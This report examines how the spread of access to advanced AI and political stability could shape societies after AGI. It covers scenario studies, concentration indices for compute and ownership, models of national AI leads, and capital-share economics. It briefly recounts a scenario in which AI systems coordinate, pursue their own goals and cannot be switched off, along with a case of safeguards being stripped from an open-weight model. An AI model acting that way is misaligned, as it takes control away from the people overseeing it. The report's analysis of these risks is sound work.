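# Access to advanced AI, political stability and the societies that could follow AGI

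## The question, its assumptions and the four combinations

Political economy is the study of how wealth and power shape one another, including who produces a society's goods, who owns the means to produce them, who governs, and what each group can demand of the others. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all economically useful human work at least as well as people, would disrupt all of these relations at once. Which kinds of society could last after that depends largely on how widely access to the AI is shared and whether the political order is stable.

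At present most people have some leverage over those who employ and govern them, because employers and governments need them. Workers can strike or quit. A government funded by taxes loses revenue when people stop earning, hide their income or leave. A ruler needs soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. People who neither work nor serve in the army or police also have protections, such as votes, courts and property rights. But these protections developed in societies whose rulers depended on their populations, and nobody knows how well they would hold if that dependence ended.

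A dispute over American ports illustrates this leverage. In *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, Leicht recounts how the dockworkers' union blocked a push to automate US ports, although rival countries had already automated theirs. The union won while the ports still depended on its members' labour, whereas a strike at an automated port would stop very little. Leicht expects many more such groups to emerge among white-collar workers, who are richer and more visible than the dockers, but he counts the "rapidly falling influence of the displaced" among the forces that might overcome their resistance. He therefore advises making deals far in advance, while both sides still have something to offer.

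### The two assumptions

The first assumption is that AGI arrives. Definitions of AGI vary. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses the term for systems that reach human level on a wide variety of tasks. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, uses it for AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Under either definition, electricians, nurses and infantry might keep their jobs, and the leverage those jobs give them, for years after AGI arrives. The argument about lost leverage therefore requires a stricter definition, under which machines also do nearly all physical work.

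When AGI might arrive is uncertain by decades. In August 2026 CNAS noted that steady progress had contributed to forecasts of AGI in the near to medium term, but declined to judge whether or when it would come. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their results, published in January 2024 and cited by Pavel and colleagues, put the chance of machines automating all human tasks by 2047 at 50 percent. The date affects how long societies have to prepare, but not which end states are possible.

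The second assumption is that AI systems mostly do what their controllers intend, which researchers call alignment. Without alignment, the question of access would matter much less, because having a system would not mean being able to direct it. Pavel and colleagues call this a significant assumption in their first scenario and note that researchers still debate how to achieve alignment. Their scenario "The AGI Coup" assumes the opposite. In it, hastily built systems coordinate with one another, pursue their own goals and become so essential that nobody can switch them off. Pavel and colleagues add that people might also hand over authority voluntarily for the sake of efficiency. A system that is aligned in this sense can still do harm, because it obeys whoever controls it, including a tyrant or a blackmailer.

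### Four layers of access

Access means what a person or group can do with advanced AI, and it has four layers: use, computing capacity, ownership and control. A baker who pays a monthly fee for an AI model that does her accounts has use. She also has computing capacity if a machine in her back room can run such a model when the supplier's service fails or its price doubles. If her pension fund holds shares in the supplier, she has a small degree of ownership, which gives her a claim on the profits. Control is the power to decide what developers train AI systems to do, whose instructions the systems follow and who may use them. The supplier's managers have control over the baker's service because they can change overnight which requests the model refuses, or close her account.

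A person can have one of these layers without the others. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, gives the baker part of the control because the supplier cannot take the file back, but it is of little use to her if she lacks the hardware to run it.

Diffuse access means that many independent people or groups hold capable AI on every layer that matters for income and power. Concentrated access means that a few people or organisations hold the most capable AI, or can cut others off from it. The number of users does little to distinguish the two. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, describes a scenario called Big AI, in which assistants come as standard on phones and laptops while three American companies hold roughly 85 percent of the global market for advanced systems. In one of its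 two endings, Silicon Blackmail, the EU tries to tighten its data rules, the companies warn that they might leave the European market, and the EU weakens the rules. Nearly everyone in this scenario can use AI, but very few control it, and the EU is not among them despite its legal powers.

### What counts as stable

A stable order is a society whose rules for holding and passing on power survive shocks without violent breakdown. The shock may be a lost war, an economic slump, a contested election or, in the case of AGI, the disappearance of most paid work.

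A stable political order can be unjust. North Korea's has been stable so far, with power passing twice from father to son, but that stability does not count in its favour. A stable order can also go through unrest. Students and strikers brought much of France to a halt in May 1968, and the constitution of 1958 is still in force. Protest can give a government the warning it needs to change course, while a lack of protest may only mean that people are afraid.

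Lock-in means that a state of affairs has become very hard for anyone to change over very long periods. A stable democracy can replace its government every few years and amend its constitution, so stability does not imply lock-in. A society can also be locked in without being politically stable, as when generals overthrow one another for decades while the same families keep the land. Silicon Blackmail is a borderline case. Elections continue, most people accept the companies' power in return for progress, and the arrangement looks settled, but the story ends in 2029, far too early to tell whether anyone could still undo it. AGI may make stable orders more likely to be locked in, because people could lose the leverage they have used to reform such orders in the past.

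### The four combinations

Access and stability together give four combinations. This report uses them to organize arguments that different authors have made about individual combinations, and credit for each argument belongs to its author.

| | Stable order | Unstable order |
|---|---|---|
| **Diffuse access** | Many groups hold capable AI and settle their disputes over income and power by rules that survive the shocks. | Many groups hold capable AI, and some of them attack, extort or break away faster than public institutions can respond. |
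| **Concentrated access** | A few hold the AI, and everyone else lives on terms that the few set, whether generous or harsh. | A few hold the AI, and rivals inside or outside their circle fight to take it from them. |

Each cell covers a wide range of societies. A state that owns all the AI and pays every citizen a comfortable income belongs in the same cell as a police state that pays them nothing, if both last. Many societies would fall between cells, such as one where a dozen firms compete but all rent computing capacity from the same two suppliers.

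The first step in placing a society in the grid, and judging whether it would stay there, is to measure access on each of the four layers. The second is to find out who receives the income the machines earn, and whether it reaches them as wages, profits, rents or public payments. The third is to find out who can give orders that others carry out, whose support a ruler must keep, and whether the rest of the population could remove him. Income comes before political power because money buys supporters, and because people who live on a payment are poorly placed to oppose whoever can stop it. Since no society has yet lived with AGI, the fourth step is to check the reasoning against history, above all against states whose rulers had little need of their people's work or taxes. The last step is to describe the four combinations in detail and ask which measures could move a society from one to another.

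### RAND's eight outcomes

Two published sets of scenarios use an axis similar to access. For the RAND set, Pavel and colleagues reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them. The scenarios differ in whether one actor leads AGI development or several race for it, and in which of four outcomes follows for national power.

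| Outcome | Several actors race | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries gain | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The eight futures were picked for their impact, not their likelihood, and are not presented as a complete set. Three fall outside the assumptions above because development halts in two of them and the machines do not obey in the third, The AGI Coup. The other five bear directly on the grid. The Wild Frontier comes closest to diffuse access without stability, since AGI is cheap, spreads to companies, criminals and political radicals, and strains the resources of every state.

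The axis, however, measures who develops AGI, which can differ considerably from who has access to it. Cold War 2 counts as decentralised because the United States and China both develop AGI, but only large firms and states can afford it, so access within either country might be highly concentrated. In The New '90s, which counts as centralised, the US government controls development, but the data centres serve both small and large companies.

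Stability is not a separate axis in the RAND set and appears only in the stories. Authoritarian Advantage shows why it deserves separate treatment. In that scenario, China uses AGI for near-perfect surveillance and repression at home, while the United States struggles with unemployment, disinformation and civil unrest. A single cell of the RAND table therefore contains both a society that holds together and one that is coming under severe strain. RAND considers citizens' well-being and the labour market where it finds them important, but gives no systematic account of who receives the income. It also treats a case in which the great powers all gain at the expense of the rest of the world as a variant of the first two outcomes, although this may be the main concern for most countries.

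### The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios

The European set combines two variables, how concentrated AI development is and how fast AI progresses. Its five scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings. They run to 2029 or 2032, and not all of them reach AGI. In Plateau, progress stalls, and in Big AI, the systems still need human oversight.

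Considering the speed of change improves on the four-way grid, because two societies with the same access to AI and the same constitution could fare very differently at different speeds. In A Bright Winter, the kinder ending of Plateau, the slower pace gives most people time to adapt. In Take-off, governments launch retraining programmes and then find that AI may take over many of the new jobs within a year.

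Open models circulate in both endings of Plateau, so access is similar, but the endings differ in capability as well as stability. In A Bright Winter, a huge training run disappoints, large organisations adopt AI-assisted defences and life goes on. In Decentralised Mayhem, the training run succeeds, a research collective breaks the safeguards of an open-weight model, and ransomware overwhelms retailers and local governments. The mayhem may therefore come from stronger AI as much as from weaker institutions.

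The way the Centre for Future Generations built the set explains what it leaves out. The Centre began with 25 factors and kept nine, including automated AI research, powerful open-weight models and a binding international safety agreement. It treated each as a yes-or-no matter, which makes 512 combinations. It discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and reworked these with the help of 20 outside experts. Job loss was among the factors it dropped, because it considered job loss largely a result of how autonomous the AI is. This is reasonable for a study of AI development, but it removes much of what a study of political economy needs to explain, because the same degree of automation can leave people destitute or comfortable, depending on who owns the machines and what the state does with the proceeds.

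The Centre also left out worlds with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse. It did so because it thought misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because it considered such worlds unlikely. Yet they are one of the main candidates for the grid's combination of diffuse access and a stable order. Someone who reads only the published scenarios could conclude that powerful open models always end badly, when that pattern comes from how the Centre chose its scenarios.

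### What two axes leave out

Any scheme with two axes merges things that can vary separately. Access, for example, combines four layers. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* shows the difficulty when it contrasts development under "a single dominant actor" with development by several competitors. Read literally, that would put the three companies of Big AI on the decentralised side, although they act together against the EU.

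Access and stability also influence each other. A government that fears disorder may restrict access, and the people shut out may then cause that disorder. Pavel and colleagues concede that their own axes are "not fully independent", since political decisions affect how concentrated development becomes, which in turn affects the political result.

Sometimes a third factor drives both access and stability. In RAND's Multilateral Coalition scenario, AI favours neither attack nor defence, so governments can tolerate wide deployment. In The New '90s, AI finds security holes much more easily than it fixes them, so the US government takes control. Someone who compared only access and stability in these two scenarios might attribute an effect of the technology to the concentration of control.

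Whether access to AI is diffuse also depends on scale, because a country can spread AI widely among its own citizens and deny it to foreigners. Leicht expects large gaps between countries by default, as states guard model weights, computing capacity and military systems, and he warns that governments that feel shut out may turn to sabotage or war. A society that is diffuse and stable at home could therefore also be one of the few countries that hold advanced AI and have to defend it.

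Adding more factors would capture more of this but reduce clarity. The Centre for Future Generations chose its method to get beyond two-axis frameworks, but it still presented its five scenarios on two axes, which Özcan and colleagues describe as "not precisely defined".

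## Measuring how widely access is spread

Whether access is diffuse or concentrated depends on how many independent people or groups have it at each of the four layers: use, computing capacity, ownership and control. Each layer needs its own measure. User numbers and surveys measure use, chip counts measure capacity, and shareholdings measure part of ownership. No statistic measures control, so an analyst has to infer it from contracts, release terms and who could cut off others' access.

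### Use

Use is the easiest layer to measure and the most widely spread. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, serves around one billion people, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates trends in AI, largely from company disclosures. Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. The share of American firms using AI, as measured by a US Census Bureau survey question, rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026.

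Users can also choose among suppliers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, examined traffic on OpenRouter, which passes requests to models from many developers. In July 2026, a dozen suppliers shared the traffic, and the largest had 19 percent. Chinese open-weight models received about 66 percent of the traffic. However, OpenRouter is a single platform whose customers came to it to shop around, so its figures probably overstate how easily the average ChatGPT user would switch.

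Counting users also hides large differences in how much AI each one uses. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week counts as one user, and so does a company that runs a thousand AI agents around the clock. The amount of AI work each user can command would be a better measure, but it requires usage records that developers mostly keep private.

People can have an AI model on their phone and still be disadvantaged by the AI systems that others use. In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) expect lenders, insurers and governments to hand decisions to AI systems that favour people with verifiable records. A street trader without bookkeeping might have a capable assistant and still be refused a loan by a bank's system, which leaves her with fewer records and a worse chance next time. The paper makes an argument and presents no data of its own, but adoption figures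 would count the people it describes as having access.

### A concentration index

For capacity and ownership, the distribution of shares matters more than the number of holders. Competition authorities summarise it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all holders' percentage shares. The index is 10,000 (100²) when one holder has everything and near zero when there are very many tiny holders.

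Suppose that five organisations hold 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 percent of a country's AI computing capacity. Then

HHI = 40² + 25² + 15² + 10² + 10² = 1,600 + 625 + 225 + 100 + 100 = 2,650.

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized holders that would produce the same value. Here that number is about 3.8, although five organisations have capacity. US agencies treat a market as highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800, which is equivalent to fewer than about 5.6 equal holders.

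Because the index squares each share, it responds mainly to the largest holders. In the example, merging the two smallest organisations raises the index to 2,850, equivalent to 3.5 equal holders, while merging the two largest raises it to 4,650, equivalent to 2.2.

The index assumes that holders act independently. If the three companies in the Big AI scenario split their 85 percent of the market evenly, the index is about 2,400, equivalent to slightly more than four equal holders. When they act together against the EU, they count as one holder, and the index is at least 7,225, equivalent to at most 1.4 equal holders. An analyst therefore has to know who would side with whom in a dispute before deciding which holders to count as one.

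The result also depends on how the analyst defines the market. Akimitsu cites research that found that concentration in American product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. For AI, an analyst could measure concentration among developers of the most capable models, among all owners of AI chips, or among countries, and the results differ considerably.

### Computing capacity

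Epoch AI estimated how much computing capacity five leading developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference (running finished models). It measured capacity in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. The table shows its median estimates and each developer's share of their combined total.

| Developer | Capacity used (H100 equivalents) | Share among the five |
|---|---|---|
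| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% |

These shares give an index of about 2,220, or 4.5 equal holders, although the estimates are rough and Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. One of these developers has a billion users, so a society can have that many users and still have only four or five effective holders of the capacity behind the leading models. The most common error in arguments about access to AI is treating the number of users as evidence that control is widely spread.

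The index would be much lower if it covered all AI chips. In a separate estimate, Epoch AI put OpenAI's share of the world's operational AI capacity at 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025, and the combined share of the top developers at probably under half. If their combined share were half, the five developers would contribute about 555 points to a worldwide index. Much of the remaining capacity serves cloud customers or runs advertising and search. The narrow market is the right one for asking who could build the most capable system, but the market for all AI chips is more relevant to who could run a model that already exists. The gap between the two indexes may shrink, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding capacity faster than the world as a whole.

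The people and companies that use AI chips often do not own them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). These shares imply a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least about 1,150, the value it would have if the other four companies had equal shares and countless tiny owners held the rest. Ownership is therefore at least as concentrated as it would be among nine owners with equal shares.

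OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing capacity, and Google, one of Anthropic's main suppliers, trains competing models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the cloud company's and warns that outside investors own part of some data centres. An ownership table therefore shows which companies could cut off others' access to chips more reliably than it shows who profits from them.

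Secondary sources sometimes get these figures wrong. Epoch AI's estimates do not support Stead and Hobbs's claim, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies together hold just over 5 percent, less than any one of the five American companies. Meta and Oracle must therefore hold more than 10 percent between them, which leaves at most about 61 percent for the other three.

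Counting by country makes the distribution look far more unequal. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), an article from a Taiwanese news service, reports estimates that Epoch AI published in October 2026. By these estimates, the United States had acquired 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 and 78 percent of what was added in the first half of 2026. China had about 18 percent of the chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips. The article wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington, so its details deserve some caution, but the Indian outlet ABP Live gives the same figures for the United States and puts India's share at 1.6 percent.

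China's 10 percent is about twice the share that Epoch AI gave Chinese companies in April. For the April estimate, Epoch AI allocated chip sales to owners and left out smuggled chips, while the October estimate relies mainly on customs records. China has a small share of the hardware in both estimates, although its developers account for most of the traffic on OpenRouter.

Concentration is most extreme in chip production. Akimitsu calculated the index for each stage of the supply chain, using data available in July 2026. The last column converts his results into the equivalent number of equal-sized holders.

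| Stage | HHI | Equal-sized holders |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading models (OpenRouter traffic) | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud services | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Gallium production, by country | 9,804 | 1.0 |

Akimitsu concludes that the debate about AI monopolies has focused on the least concentrated part of the supply chain. He also explains that a monopoly over a cheap input matters because the supplier can withhold it. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, a 10 percent rise in its price would add only a hundredth of a percent to that cost, but without gallium the chip cannot be made. China, which produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, required export licences for it in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. Access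 is also concentrated when a few can cut others off, so a supplier with that power belongs in the measurement even if it never trains a model.

Model development can again look widely spread when measured by company but concentrated when measured by country. Akimitsu reports an index of around 490 for the leading models that each developer released in 2025, which corresponds to about 20 equal developers. When models are grouped by country, the index for the first seven months of 2026 was 5,539, which corresponds to 1.8 equal countries. The country figure covers only 23 models and may change, but the United States and China clearly dominate.

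### Ownership and control

Some of the companies that own the chips also own part of the AI companies. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, describes how large technology companies have built up growing stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, in some cases trading computing capacity for a claim on profits. None of the stakes gives control, and Siegler reads them as hedges against the failure of the investors' own AI work. But a cloud company that supplies a developer, owns part of it and competes with it has several reasons to want it to survive and several ways to put pressure on it. The two are therefore not fully independent, and an index that counts them as separate holders will understate concentration.

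A practical test of control is to ask who could, by their own decision, change what a group of people can do with AI next week. For the baker with her monthly subscription, that includes her supplier, the cloud company that hosts the model, and any government able to give either of them orders. If she ran an open-weight model on her own machine, she would depend on the developer only for a better version.

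The release of the strongest models in 2026 shows how finely developers can divide access:

- Anthropic offers one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards.
- OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattack and defence, and OpenAI said that it would give the full cyber functions only to a small group of testers.
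- Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted who could use it at first.

These were the terms at the start of October 2026, and developers can change them at any time. Developers' main stated reason for the restrictions is the risk of misuse. A delay like Argon's matters little if everyone gets the same model a few weeks later, but restrictions on particular functions can last as long as the developer wants. The two Claude versions share the same underlying model, and Anthropic decides who gets which safeguards, so control does not depend on technical capability alone. A survey of users would count all these people as having access to the latest AI. To measure control, an analyst has to list the tiers, the functions missing from each, and the person or body that decides who moves up.

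Stead and Hobbs describe how power can be concentrated even when use is widespread. A developer might make its systems widely available and still capture almost all of the economic benefit, which would give it a dominant position through market forces. In that case, a rising number of users would be a sign that power was becoming more concentrated.

Of the four layers, the most concentrated one that matters for income and power limits how widely access is spread, so it would be a mistake to average them. On the 2026 figures, the United States has very wide use, several large chip owners with stakes in one another's partners, and a handful of companies that decide who may use the strongest models and for what. This puts it nearer the concentrated end of the scale, although competition between those companies keeps it well away from control by a single holder. India is more exposed because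 it has very little of the world's computing capacity and foreign companies set the terms, even though its citizens may use the same AI models as Americans.

### What moves access

Training a leading model is a large one-time cost, while serving each additional customer costs comparatively little. If training costs a billion dollars, a developer with 10 million customers has to recover 100 dollars from each, while one with 200 million has to recover only 5. The larger developer can charge less or spend more on its next model. *Concentrating intelligence* (2025), by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, is the main economic treatment of this advantage. According to Akimitsu's summary, it shows that economies of scale and scope in computing capacity, data and talent push the market for large general-purpose models towards concentration. Economies of scope arise because one model can serve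 many trades, so a developer that leads in programming can enter law or medicine without starting again. The OpenRouter figures suggest that this tendency has not yet produced a monopoly, at least among customers who shop around.

The cost of competing in AI is growing quickly. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than 3 trillion dollars in future spending, about 1.3 trillion for leases and 1.9 trillion for other purchases, according to Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Not all of it is for data centres, and the companies report their commitments differently, so the total is only a rough guide to what a new competitor would have to spend. A collapse in spending would not necessarily spread access more widely. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) draws a comparison with the railroads and warns that dominant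 firms could absorb failing rivals unless regulators act first.

Spending on inference has become almost as important as spending on training. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its computing capacity to run its products and about half for research, including training. A small company with a copy of a model file has the same model as a large company, but the large company can run a million copies while the small one runs ten. When AI does most of the work, the number of copies a company runs determines the size of its workforce.

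Cheaper inference helps both the small company and the large one. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so each unit of hardware did almost 1.8 times as much work. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has also increased about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The small company can soon afford eighteen copies instead of ten, which may be all it needs to do its accounts. But it gains nothing on the large company where the number of copies decides the outcome, as in a price war or a cyberattack. Whether falling costs spread access therefore depends on whether a fixed level of AI is enough or whether people need to match their rivals.

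Imitation makes access to advanced AI less concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag the best closed ones by about four months. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), an article on a trading-news site, reports an estimate, attributed to the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, that the United States leads China by around six and a half months. By that estimate, America's roughly 16-fold advantage in training capacity would by itself imply a lead of about 13 months, but distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, closes about half of that gap.

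A developer that withholds its strongest model also withholds the answers that imitators would learn from, so tiered release could lengthen the lag. Automated AI research could also increase the amount of progress that a given lag represents. If a leader's AI systems quadrupled its speed of progress, an imitator four months behind would be missing as much progress as the field now makes in sixteen months. This advantage would be temporary if imitators soon gained the same tools, unless the leader could use its head start to extend it.

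### When an early national lead lasts

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) examines this question for countries. It models two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, in a world where AI can fully replace human labour. The model tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it, and the hardware they have to run it. The leader's initial advantage fades after a few months. The outcome after that depends on whether a gap in one area widens the gaps in the others.

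When hardware is plentiful, and once the initial advantage has faded, the core of the model consists of two equations. With x for the gap in quality and z for the gap in deployment,

rate of change of x = λₓx + βz

rate of change of z = ρx + λ_z z.

The two λ terms describe how each gap changes by itself. A negative λ means the gap shrinks, for example because the follower copies the leader's methods. β measures how much the leader learns from deploying AI, and ρ measures how strongly better AI encourages further deployment. The model represents an intelligence explosion as a positive λₓ, where better AI speeds up the development of still better AI and the lead grows on its own.

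A lead can also last without one. If both λ terms are negative, the gaps still widen whenever

βρ > λₓλ_z.

The inequality holds when learning and deployment reinforce each other faster than imitation and saturation erode the lead. Sytsma illustrates this with invented cases. In the "scaling wall", both λ terms are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The left side is 0.005 and the right side is 0.0625, so the lead erodes. In the "development flywheel", both λ terms are −0.2, while β and ρ are 0.9. The left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so the lead grows even though the follower imitates quickly.

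When chips are scarce, the leader cannot deploy AI as widely as it would like. But its higher income lets it buy more chips, which allow more deployment, more learning and still more income. If this loop is strong enough, the shortage keeps the follower from catching up, even though it also slows the leader.

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges in 4,000 simulated runs of 20 years each. The runs varied in the length of the head start and in how quickly investment responded to differences in productivity. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the lead eroded and the percentage in which the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower.

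| Head start | Lead erodes, fast investment | 100-fold gap, fast investment | Lead erodes, slow investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

A longer head start hardly changes how often the lead erodes, but it makes an extreme gap more common. The remaining runs also count as divergent, but most have a much smaller gap, with the leader on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

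These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose and are not probabilities. He drew λₓ evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, a range that makes about five-eighths of the draws positive, and a positive value almost guarantees divergence. The upper limit rests on guesses that automated research speeds up software progress fourfold, that half of that progress matters for the economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely would expect leads to erode much more often than in one run out of five.

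In this model, extreme dominance results mostly from AI that improves AI. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λₓ, 80 depended on the loop from income to hardware, and only two depended on the development flywheel alone.

The cause of the gap also affects whether a follower can still respond. Sytsma reran the extreme cases with countermeasures that began once the leader was five times as rich as the follower. One package, "full-stack denial", slowed the leader's research, learning and hardware growth. At medium strength, it prevented a 100-fold gap in 67.5 percent of the cases without an intelligence explosion but in only 6.2 percent of those with one. A milder package, which limited the spread of the leader's systems to other markets, prevented the gap in 14.5 and 0.6 percent of cases respectively. Acting earlier generally helped, but this is difficult for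 governments because an early lead that will grow can look much like one that will fade.

The model leaves out alliances, wars, failures to control AI and most political reactions, any of which could end a lead or entrench it. It also treats each bloc as a single actor. A country could keep a decisive lead over the rest of the world whether its AI belonged to one ministry or to thousands of firms. The loop from income to hardware could also operate between companies, but staff, customers and ideas usually move more easily between companies than between rival states. A company's lead may therefore erode under conditions in which a country's would last.

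## Working out who receives the income

A country that leads in AI could become very rich while most of its people receive little of the money. A government has to fund public payments largely out of wages, profits and rents, so the first number to find is the capital share, the part of national income that goes to the owners of machines, software, land and other assets. In rich countries it has historically fluctuated between 20 and 40 percent, with the rest going to workers as wages, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), an essay by an economist at Epoch AI and a podcaster. An analyst then has to find out who owns the capital and how much of the income from it they reinvest.

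### How automation changes the capital share

Automation changes the capital share in two stages. First, machines take over tasks that people used to do, and the pay for those tasks goes to the machines' owners instead of to workers. Then, because machines have become more useful, people invest in more of them, which can raise or lower the owners' share depending on how easily capital can replace labour in production.

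Economists measure that ease with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 2 percent more machines per worker, σ is 2. The standard formula for output with a constant elasticity is

Y = [aKʳ + (1 − a)Lʳ]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and a is the weight of capital in production. If machines and workers each earn what one more of them would add to output, the capital share is

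akʳ / (akʳ + 1 − a),

where k is capital per worker. Suppose that a is 0.4 and k starts at 1, so that the capital share starts at 40 percent, and that k then grows to 100. With σ at 2, r is 0.5 and kʳ is 10, which gives a capital share of 4 / 4.6, or 87 percent. With σ at 0.5, r is −1 and kʳ is 0.01, which gives 0.004 / 0.604, or less than 1 percent.

| Elasticity (σ) | Capital share at k = 1 | At k = 10 | At k = 100 | Wage at k = 100, compared with k = 1 |
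|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 6% | 0.7% | 2.7 times as high |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 6.3 times as high |
| 2 | 40% | 68% | 87% | 4.6 times as high |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 40% | 87% | 98.5% | unchanged |

When σ is low, owners harm one another by investing. Trammell and Patel compare them to the owners of oases in a desert. Each new well earns money for whoever digs it, but if everyone digs, water becomes so cheap that the owners together earn less than before, and the people who drink the water benefit instead.

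The last column of the table shows that the wage can rise even when workers' share of income falls. With σ at 2, the wage rises 4.6-fold while the income of capital owners rises 46-fold, leaving workers much better off than before but much poorer than the owners.

But wages can fall during the first stage, before the extra machines arrive. If automation raises a from 0.4 to 0.7 while capital per worker stays at 1, output in this formula does not change and the wage drops by half. With σ at 1, capital per worker would then have to grow 2.7-fold for the wage to recover. The real drop would probably be smaller, because firms adopt machines to save money, which would raise output. A smaller drop would still matter to the people who live through the years before wages recover.

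### Which case full automation resembles

Past economies resemble the top row of the table. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour. They also note that most inventions save labour, which suggests that labour has been the scarce input. Extra capital is of little use without enough labour to use it, just as a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. They therefore reject the economist Thomas Piketty's historical claim, in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), that the accumulation of capital by the rich has long tended to widen inequality.

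Full automation would resemble the bottom two rows. Once machines can operate, repair and build other machines, an additional machine is useful without a worker, so its value falls much more slowly as machines multiply. In the extreme case where machines are perfect substitutes for workers, a worker cannot earn more than it costs to have a machine do the same job, and if that cost falls, so does the wage. Trammell and Patel conclude that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

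Automation has to be nearly complete for this to happen. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that labour's share could even rise if people remained indispensable for some important goods, because those goods would become the bottleneck. No existing industry tests this. Trammell said on Patel's podcast in June 2026 that even American computers and electronics have a capital share of only about 50 percent when the labour of all suppliers is counted. Past data therefore cannot establish what σ will be after AGI.

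Economists also disagree about whether the capital share has already begun to rise. Trammell and Patel cite a share of 44 percent for American businesses outside farming, though they note that the share for the whole economy is lower and has changed less. On the podcast, the economist Alex Imas pointed to research that finds no fall in labour's share once the accounting rules are held constant.

### Whether the capital share would reach 100 percent

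In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could raise the capital share but doubts that it would reach 100 percent. People add machines only while the return on one more machine covers its loss of value plus the reward that savers want for waiting. AI equipment loses value quickly because better equipment soon replaces it. Albrecht suggests that it might lose 30 percent a year and that savers might want 3 percent on top, so investment would stop once the return fell below 33 percent.

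The formula above shows how much depends on this threshold. With σ at 2, and with an initial capital stock equal to one year's output, the yearly return on capital is

0.16 + 0.24/√k.

The return on capital falls from 40 percent when capital per worker (k) is 1 to about 18 percent when k is 100, and it never falls below 16 percent. If investors need a return of 33 percent, they stop adding capital per worker once it has doubled, and capital's share of income settles at 48 percent. If they need only 10 percent, they never stop, and capital's share approaches 100 percent. These returns are unrealistically high for today's economy, but the same technology leads to very different distributions of income depending on how fast machines become obsolete.

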